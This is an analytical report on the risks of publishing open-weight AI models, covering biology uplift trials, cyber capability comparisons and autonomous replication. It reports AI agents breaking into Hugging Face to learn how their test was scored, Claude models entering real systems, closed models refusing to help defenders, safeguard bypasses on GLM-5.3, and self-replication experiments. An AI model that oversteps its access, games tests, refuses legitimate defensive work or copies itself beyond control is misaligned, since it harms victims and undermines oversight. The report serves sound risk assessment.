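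The exception deserves more weight than Wallace and colleagues give it. For one test, OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to write up procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so no model could have memorised the answers. Both the original and the modified gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it. This test is probably the closest to real laboratory work, and it showed the clearest gain over models that were already public.

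The hacking version's improvement fell within the margin of error, and it scored below o3 on every test. On simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues blamed general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a command would take, which extra training on hacking did not fix.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High. OpenAI published the weights.

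OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. It defined High, chose most of the tests, built the attacker's version and decided what the scores meant. It had also rated o3 below High itself, and a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss it had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. However, SecureBio took part in some of the testing, and outsiders, including the evaluation group METR, commented on the work. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, which worked against OpenAI's interest by making gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison. Other shortcuts made it look safer. The training dataset was small and the tools were simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model.

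The test reveals little about models released in 2026. The paper reporting it anticipated this, warning that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High. The US government's voluntary safety tests would be one outside check, and *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for extending them to open-weight models.

Later developers have used gpt-oss as part of the baseline for their own models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that its model is at or below the level of gpt-oss and two other open models in biology and chemistry. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the effect of Beam, another open-weight model, on biological risk as "Limited" and compares Beam with twelve open models, including gpt-oss and Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues also foresaw this use of released models, and advised developers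 to consider absolute risk as well.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers questions well may still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received no laboratory training apart from safety rules, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the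 classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether participants finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether the models helped or hindered.

There were signs that the models helped with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis afterwards that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore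 have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them, though the most likely effect is modest help.

The trial guarded against bias better than OpenAI's test did. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sat on the advisory board but had no authority over the design. The trial's weakness was its small size. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

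The trial makes a tenfold effect very unlikely for beginners using models from mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so models about as good as those in the trial have probably been free to download for most of 2026. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much help is already available from models that can't be recalled.

The study by Hong and colleagues is a poor guide to the best current models, and they warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave people wrong sequences and materials, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. Participants also used the models clumsily, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants with models found them less helpful in week eight than in week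 two. Better answers may not help much when someone needs to see how a task is done.

### From information to mass death

An attacker needs a motive, then materials, then the ability to make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. He must succeed at every stage to kill anyone. The expected number of attacks is therefore roughly the number of people who try multiplied by their chance of success at each stage. This treats the stages as independent, which is not quite true. The table uses invented numbers for a ten-year period and groups everything between getting the materials and the release under "production".

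| Situation | People who try | Get materials | Succeed in production | Release works | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 50 | 20% | 2% | 10% | 0.020 |
| Models multiply production success by 1.4 | 50 | 20% | 2.8% | 10% | 0.028 |
| Models multiply it by 2.6 | 50 | 20% | 5.2% | 10% | 0.052 |
| By 1.4, and tighter controls halve access to materials | 50 | 10% | 2.8% | 10% | 0.014 |
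| By 1.4, and twice as many people try | 100 | 20% | 2.8% | 10% | 0.056 |

Tighter control of materials more than cancels the modest help models give with production. But Guerra raises the possibility that models persuade people that an attack is feasible, leading more of them to try. That could matter more than any laboratory advice, and neither a quiz nor a laboratory trial would detect it.

Hong and colleagues measured only the part of the production stage that takes place in a stocked laboratory, which leaves out acquiring the materials and setting up the laboratory. Models may be starting to help with more than advice. Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software on their own, could begin to operate specialised biological design programs. This could lower the expertise an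 attacker needs. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on such work, including controlling laboratory robots. The design programs may become dangerous themselves. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), scientists showed in 2026 that AI models can design entirely new viruses, though these viruses infect bacteria, not people.

How much a model helps also depends on who uses it. A state weapons programme has its own experts, and Guerra doubts that model safeguards would slow down a sophisticated one. Complete beginners mostly fail in the laboratory with or without a model. People with some training in biology but nobody to ask may gain the most, because they can tell when a model is wrong, which Hong and colleagues suggest beginners can't do. If so, trials with beginners understate the danger. Little published research measures how much models help people with laboratory experience.

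### Does biology favour the attacker?

In his July reply, Amodei doubted that wide access to models helps defenders more than attackers, and he was most worried about biology. His doubt about biology makes sense if an engineered disease is easier to start than to stop.

The history of bioterrorism suggests that carrying out a deadly biological attack is hard. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows killed nobody with them. It killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon. In 1984 another sect infected more than 700 people in Oregon with salmonella, and all of them survived. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence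 laboratory.

These cases are few, and all of them predate today's AI. The deadliest attack came from a specialist, which fits the view that the main obstacle is getting the necessary skill, which models might supply. But Aum had specialists and still failed, so skill can't be the only obstacle.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how supposedly learned only by doing. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that language models can put much of this know-how into words. Making explosives is different from making viruses, but the trial in Cambridge partly supports their view. The researchers had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because people traditionally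 learn it from a mentor. More than half of the group without models managed it using only the internet, though nearly everyone failed at the later stages.

The best-known barrier outside the model is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works equally well against someone using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, because it controls the material and not the information. In its defence strategy, RAND recommends nine measures, including more screening, faster outbreak response and better tracing of attackers. But RAND (2026) cautions that several of these lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and that some will take years to build.

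AI could also weaken the screening. *ABC-Bench* includes a test of whether agents can evade it and recommends that developers suppress that ability in every model, open or closed. According to *Bioweapons*, an unsigned research summary, AI-designed toxins got past more than 75% of screening until companies updated their software, which then caught about 97%. The summary calls even the improved detection incomplete, and its figures are second-hand, but they suggest that defenders can repair such a gap once someone finds it.

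Stopping an outbreak takes longer. COVID-19 vaccines came into use within a year of the virus's discovery, a record, but the disease still killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million in under two years. AI may speed up part of the response. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Even if a model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions while the disease was spreading.

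Before an outbreak, defenders have several chances to stop an attack, and most known attempts failed on their own. Once a contagious disease is spreading, the attacker has the advantage. Publishing a capable model's weights lowers one of the early obstacles to an attack. It helps the response less, because a vaccine laboratory can often get the same abilities from a closed developer that checks its customers, and a terrorist is less likely to pass. Some honest researchers will also fail the check or live where the developer doesn't sell access, and they lose something when models stay closed. On biology, though, Amodei seems to have the stronger argument, provided that models can teach the skills attackers lack. Guerra told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

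### How the estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat benchmark scores as a measure of real ability. In the trial, some of the models that then scored highest on biology benchmarks did not detectably raise the share of beginners who finished. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores can also be too high because the questions resemble the training data.

Average scores can also hide large gains on difficult tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer give testers any useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. Suppose every model can answer 80 of a test's 100 questions, and a new model raises the number of correct answers among the other 20 from 2 to 12. The score rises from 82% to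 92%, which looks like ordinary progress, but the new model answers six times as many of the questions that distinguish between models.

Weak testing, by contrast, makes a model look safer than it is. Beam's developers asked the model each knowledge question once, without tools. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's modified gpt-oss came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser, so a test without a browser leaves out one of these sources. Small formatting errors matter too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that some models copied a dollar sign into their answers in Beam's tests, and a scorer that looks for an exact match treats such an answer as missing.

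No published trial has yet tested how much 2026 models help people in a real laboratory, and a convincing one would have to be large. If 6.6% of beginners finish without a model, then by a standard calculation a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, four times as many as in Cambridge. It would also be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then there were newer models. This delay matters less for open-weight models, because the weights stay in circulation. The results of a trial of Kimi K3 would still apply to Kimi K3 in three years, though they would not account for tools and extra training that people had added by then.

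## Measuring help with cyberattacks, and what defenders gain

A model's help with cyberattacks is easier to measure than its help with biology. A cyberattack consists of code and commands, so the model can carry out much of it, whereas a person who gets biology advice from a model still has to do the laboratory work. Testers build a copy of a company's network, give a model access to it and record how far it gets. This test is closer to a real cyberattack than a biology quiz is to a real biological attack, although usually nobody defends the copied network.

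### Why cyber needs its own estimate

Hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming. When Z.ai launched its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had kept the underlying model of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and only expanded the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks. The new model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose faster than the company had expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. A developer can leave research on pathogens out of the training data and still sell a good coding assistant, but it can't easily leave out hacking skill, because good programmers need to be able to spot flaws in programs.

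Attackers and defenders also use the same tools, since both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk was low, assuming that better models would not shift the balance between the two sides. Models have since become much better, so the assumption needs checking.

Most of the damage from cyberattacks is financial. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through companies around the world and cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, but it is not known to have killed anyone. Companies can restore files from backups and replace computers. So most cyberattacks do not count as catastrophes under the mass-misuse definition, however expensive they are.

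### Whether a cyberattack could kill very many people

The clearest evidence of deaths from cyberattacks comes from hospitals. Ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, can disable a hospital's records and laboratory systems for weeks and force ambulances to go elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate covers one group of patients in one country, so the real total is higher. But ransomware would have to become far more common, or hit a great many hospitals at once, to kill ten thousand people, which is about 150 times the upper figure.

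In December 2015 hackers cut the power to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by working the switches by hand. The evidence of harm from attacks on water systems is weaker still. In 2021 a Florida sheriff said that an intruder had raised the amount of lye in the town of Oldsmar's water. An operator reversed the change at once, and a former city manager later blamed an employee's mistake. To kill as many people as a pandemic, an attack on power or water would have to cause an outage that lasted for weeks across a region too large for its neighbours to help, and no cyberattack has come close to that.

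The record of past cyberattacks is less reassuring than it looks, because the attackers who could do the most damage have mostly been states, which hold back because they fear retaliation and may want to keep their access for a war. People without such reasons have usually lacked the skill. If a model gives them the skill, past restraint is a poor guide to future attacks. There are early signs that models can attack industrial systems. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gives only to selected users, completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before.

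Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected such models to increase attacks on known but unrepaired flaws, and with them the risk of large service disruptions in critical infrastructure. Any deaths would depend on how long the disruptions lasted. A cyberattack that meets the mass-misuse definition is possible, but the evidence that one is likely is weak, and weaker than for biology, where history has at least shown how much harm a contagious disease can do.

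### How far behind the open models are

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published its weights in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was at most a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons.

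The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a more mixed account of the same model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 helped develop exploits, which are working attacks on a particular flaw, but it appeared harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance matters little for a release because, as CAISI points out, someone running their own copy can bypass the safeguards.

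The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the fullest comparison in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far an open model lags by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. It tested models on 70 separate tasks, from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of experience, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated attacks. The main one has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

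| Open-weight model | Closest match on separate tasks | Closest match on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer of them. It can't tell whether GLM-5.2, which stalled about a third of the way through the 32 steps, lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI did not try hard to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The estimated lag applies only to cyber capabilities.

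The lag was also measured at a particular time. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The release of GLM-5.3 provided a partial answer within weeks.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of the new model. One of them, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can exploit flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference too small to rank the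 two models. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos at 6% and Kimi K3 at none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the model too.

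Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and was preparing to go public when it published these results. It chose the tests, ran them, and found that its own safeguards held, so its comparison of safeguards deserves little weight until someone else repeats it. The finding on capability is better supported. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai had also thought the model risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks.

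Other results suggest a wider gap when an attack takes many steps. Irregular, a security company that tests models, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Together with AISI's two lags, this suggests that open models are catching up faster at writing single exploits than at running a whole operation. Even so, three scenarios is a lot compared with 2025, when OpenAI's modified gpt-oss and every model it was compared with scored zero on simulated networks without hints.

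The scores also depend on what the testers count. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, while Anthropic reported about 12%. Both figures can be right, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress toward an exploit and Anthropic counted only complete ones. With partial credit included, the leading American models averaged 76.2% in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder, so the gap between them and GLM-5.3 looks larger on that measure than it does by Anthropic's count.

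Memorized solutions can also inflate scores. The Straits Times reports that in separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A model that remembers an old solution may be much worse at finding new flaws than its score suggests. However, an attacker could still use a remembered solution to break into systems with old, unrepaired flaws.

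As in biology, evaluators have to compare test results with what attackers can already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without such models. Tom's Hardware adds that running GLM-5.3 locally at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That will stop someone with only a laptop, but a criminal gang with ransom money can rent the hardware.

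### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents should have been isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders respond, so the defenders used open-weight models instead.

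A plausible explanation for the refusals is that someone analysing an attack asks much the same questions as someone preparing one, so a safeguard that looks only at the request can't tell them apart. GLM-5.2 complied with every request SaferAI made, which is alarming if the user is an attacker but is what a defender needs during an emergency.

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can fail the people they are supposed to protect. It is a real example of the benefit that the signatories of the July letter claim for open weights. But a single case can't show how often this happens, or whether Hugging Face would have recovered more slowly without the open models. It also can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, since the attackers here did not need them. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its staff know open models better than almost anybody.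 Few hospitals could choose one and set it up during an attack.

### Whether defenders gain more from broad access

Z.ai defended the release of GLM-5.3 on similar grounds. The journalists Baptista and Chen report its argument that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai says that its AI systems, working with Chinese security teams, have already found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Independent tests also found GLM-5.2 useful for defensive work. In a test by the security company Graphistry, it solved 28 of 59 investigation problems, the best result for an open model, while a purpose-built system using Claude Opus solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

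Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A volunteer who maintains a small program could afford to check it every week. But low prices also help an attacker, who can try a thousand targets and needs to break into only a few, whereas the volunteer has only his own program to check and is limited more by time than by money.

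A flaw still has to be repaired after it is found. When Z.ai launched the model, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws it had found. It kept most of the rest secret while it notified the affected projects. Some may have been repaired quietly, but Z.ai released the weights about two weeks after the launch, so anyone can now use the same model to look for the same flaws.

Somebody also has to sort real flaws from false alarms. Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws only after experts had screened the findings and removed duplicates, according to My Big Plunge. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, but the software's maintainers, many of them unpaid, have to go through every report they receive.

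After a developer writes a fix, every user still has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used two months later. The worm still disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and models shorten the time they need to exploit it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

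Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published flaw into an attack, and an open-weight model cuts this to one day. A system is exposed from the day the attack is ready until its owner installs the fix.

| System | Days until the owner installs the fix | Exposed when attackers need 30 days | Exposed when attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | 2 | 0 days | 1 day |
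| Hospital | 60 | 30 days | 59 days |
| Hospital that uses a model to install fixes sooner | 20 | 0 days | 19 days |
| Device whose maker has closed down | Never | Permanently | Permanently |

The change barely affects the cloud company. The hospital is better off after the release only if the model helps it install the fix within 31 days instead of 60, which is doubtful. A model might write or test a fix in an hour, but hospitals are slow for other reasons. Staff can't restart equipment that patients are using, the supplier may have to approve every change, and the hospital may have a single overworked technician. Nobody will write a fix for the abandoned device, so faster attackers reach it sooner. Water utilities and small hospitals tend to own such equipment, so the systems that matter most for mass casualties may gain least from broad access.

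The long term is more favourable to defenders. A developer who checks new software with a good model before selling it can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise find, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. If most old software is eventually replaced with software tested this way, attackers with the same model should find fewer flaws. The danger is greatest in the years before that happens, so the signatories may be right about the long-term effects of broad access but wrong about the first few years.

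One alternative is to give the best models to defenders first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models reached the public. The defenders had less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. OpenAI announced plans for tiered access for cybersecurity users in December 2025, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*. By August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Anthropic and OpenAI both required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

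Such a programme might have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had registered before the attack. It would have been awkward, though, because Hugging Face would have had to send evidence of the break-in to OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Defenders who run an open model on their own computers don't have to send the evidence to another company.

Registration also excludes people. A volunteer who maintains a program in his spare time may not belong to an organisation, and a security team in a country that the US government distrusts may not qualify. Those who get access can also lose it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June after the US government's order, businesses that relied on it began to doubt that American AI services were reliable, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.

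A developer who intends to publish anyway can give defenders a head start, as Z.ai did with its security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also used the two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Two weeks is enough for the cloud company in the table, but the hospital needs 60 days to install an existing fix, and most of the 2,436 flaws did not have one yet.

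## Estimating the risk of AI running beyond anyone's control

The estimates for biology and hacking concern people who want to do harm. An AI system can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The danger grows in a rogue deployment, when nobody is able or willing to oversee the system or shut it down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term differently, for "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". That includes agents a company could stop minutes after noticing them, but excludes agents that somebody set loose on purpose. These differences matter here because publishing weights makes agents harder to stop and lets anyone set them loose.

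After a release, a rogue deployment could begin with someone running the model as an agent and leaving it unsupervised. A model could also keep itself running by obtaining its own money, accounts and chips, regardless of what the person who started it wants.

### Agents that people set loose

Anyone with suitable hardware can leave an open-weight model running unsupervised, and some people will. In 2023 an anonymous user told an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to destroy humanity. The agent ran some web searches and posted on Twitter. OpenAI could have cut it off because GPT-4 ran on the company's servers.

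Most such agents won't get far, because the person who started one can usually stop it, and it stops anyway when nobody pays for the hardware. A worm, a program that copies itself onto other people's computers, doesn't have these limits. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that spread much faster than he had intended. It disrupted thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, and he couldn't stop it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) points out that a worm carrying an AI model could also work out how to use devices its author had never seen.

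There is little evidence so far of harm from open-model agents. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents", but he doesn't count the case as rogue AI.

### What a model needs to keep itself running

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an AI agent that nobody supports must earn enough to cover its costs, control the money itself, buy computing power, and copy itself so that shutting down one copy doesn't end the operation.

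Evaluators have mostly tested separate skills that an AI would need to run beyond anyone's control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that cover skills such as buying computing power and passing identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power in simplified tests, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

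The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no model try to replicate without being prompted. It also explained that the tests are better at ruling the ability out than at proving it, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail at the whole sequence. If a model had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each of four stages, it would have only about a 13% chance of getting through all four. It could try again, though, as long as nobody had noticed the failure.

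Later tests combine more of the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model whose weights the researchers had supplied, rather than themselves.

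Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published the newest results in October 2026. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2 completed a simplified version of the whole sequence, reaching all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for cheap devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Models small enough to fit on the devices could do many of the steps but couldn't carry them out in sequence.

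Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). A warning about small open models also suits Anthropic commercially. The missing login is a good reason to doubt the date. The instruction to spread matters less for a release decision, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it the same instruction.

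*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because only two studies addressed it and their results conflicted. It rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so they had little reason to play the danger down. None of the 19 studies closely resembled real-world conditions. Uuk and colleagues add that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible, so regulators who wait for one before acting may never get it.

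Money is the least tested requirement. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* treats agents' ability to earn money online as already demonstrated, but earning some money is easier than earning enough each month to pay for the hardware a capable model needs.

### Why public weights make this harder to stop

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

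A hidden fault in a published model can also spread to models built from it. Developers, often in other countries, make new models by modifying published ones, so one person can introduce a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only when something triggers it) that ends up in many later models. Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell who is responsible for the harm. A fault in a closed model reaches all its users too, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, but the developer can repair it for everyone at once.

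The signatories of the July letter can reply that openness helps outsiders find such faults, and Casper and colleagues agree that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible. That research helps with the next model, but it helps with the current one only to the extent that people replace their copies, and someone running a rogue agent on purpose has no reason to do so.

A better reply is that the largest models have to run in data centres, whose owners can turn off a customer's machines whether the model is open or closed. Tracing the customer may take time, but the number of data centres to check is limited. A small model running on thousands of badly secured household devices would be harder to shut down. So the open-weight models most likely to escape control may be small, efficient ones well behind the frontier. The framework by Tse and colleagues would require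 only light checks for such models.

### The agents that closed developers lost control of

The best-known unauthorised actions of 2026 mostly involved closed developers' own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left the models connected, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

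These cases don't show that open models cause fewer such incidents. Developers of closed models have had the most capable models, run them in large numbers, and test their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. They also keep records, which let Anthropic search about 481 million transcripts of its models' work after it found a fourth incident. It found no others as serious. Nobody could run such a search for GLM-5.2, so few open-model incidents would become public even if they were common.

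Closed developers could also stop the agents they had started. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out on 13 July, but they carried on inside OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when the company's monitoring flagged them and it began shutting them down. That was slow, but the agents had earned no money and bought no computing power, as ITWeb points out, so they depended on machines that other people paid for and could turn off. If they had been running an open-weight model on machines they paid for themselves, OpenAI could not have shut them down.

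This advantage may not last. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It acknowledges that companies could leave the exercise silently, and that it withheld some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. The published findings may therefore be a little too favourable to the companies.

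These incidents belong in the baseline for a release decision because they would happen whether or not another developer published its weights, but they don't show that the release is safe. An escaped agent from a closed developer would probably have no access to its own weights, but it could download an open-weight model and run that instead, much as the Claude and GPT agents did with Qwen in the May experiment. Releasing a stronger open model would give such an agent a more capable model to run.

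### How much power it would gain, and how much warning there would be

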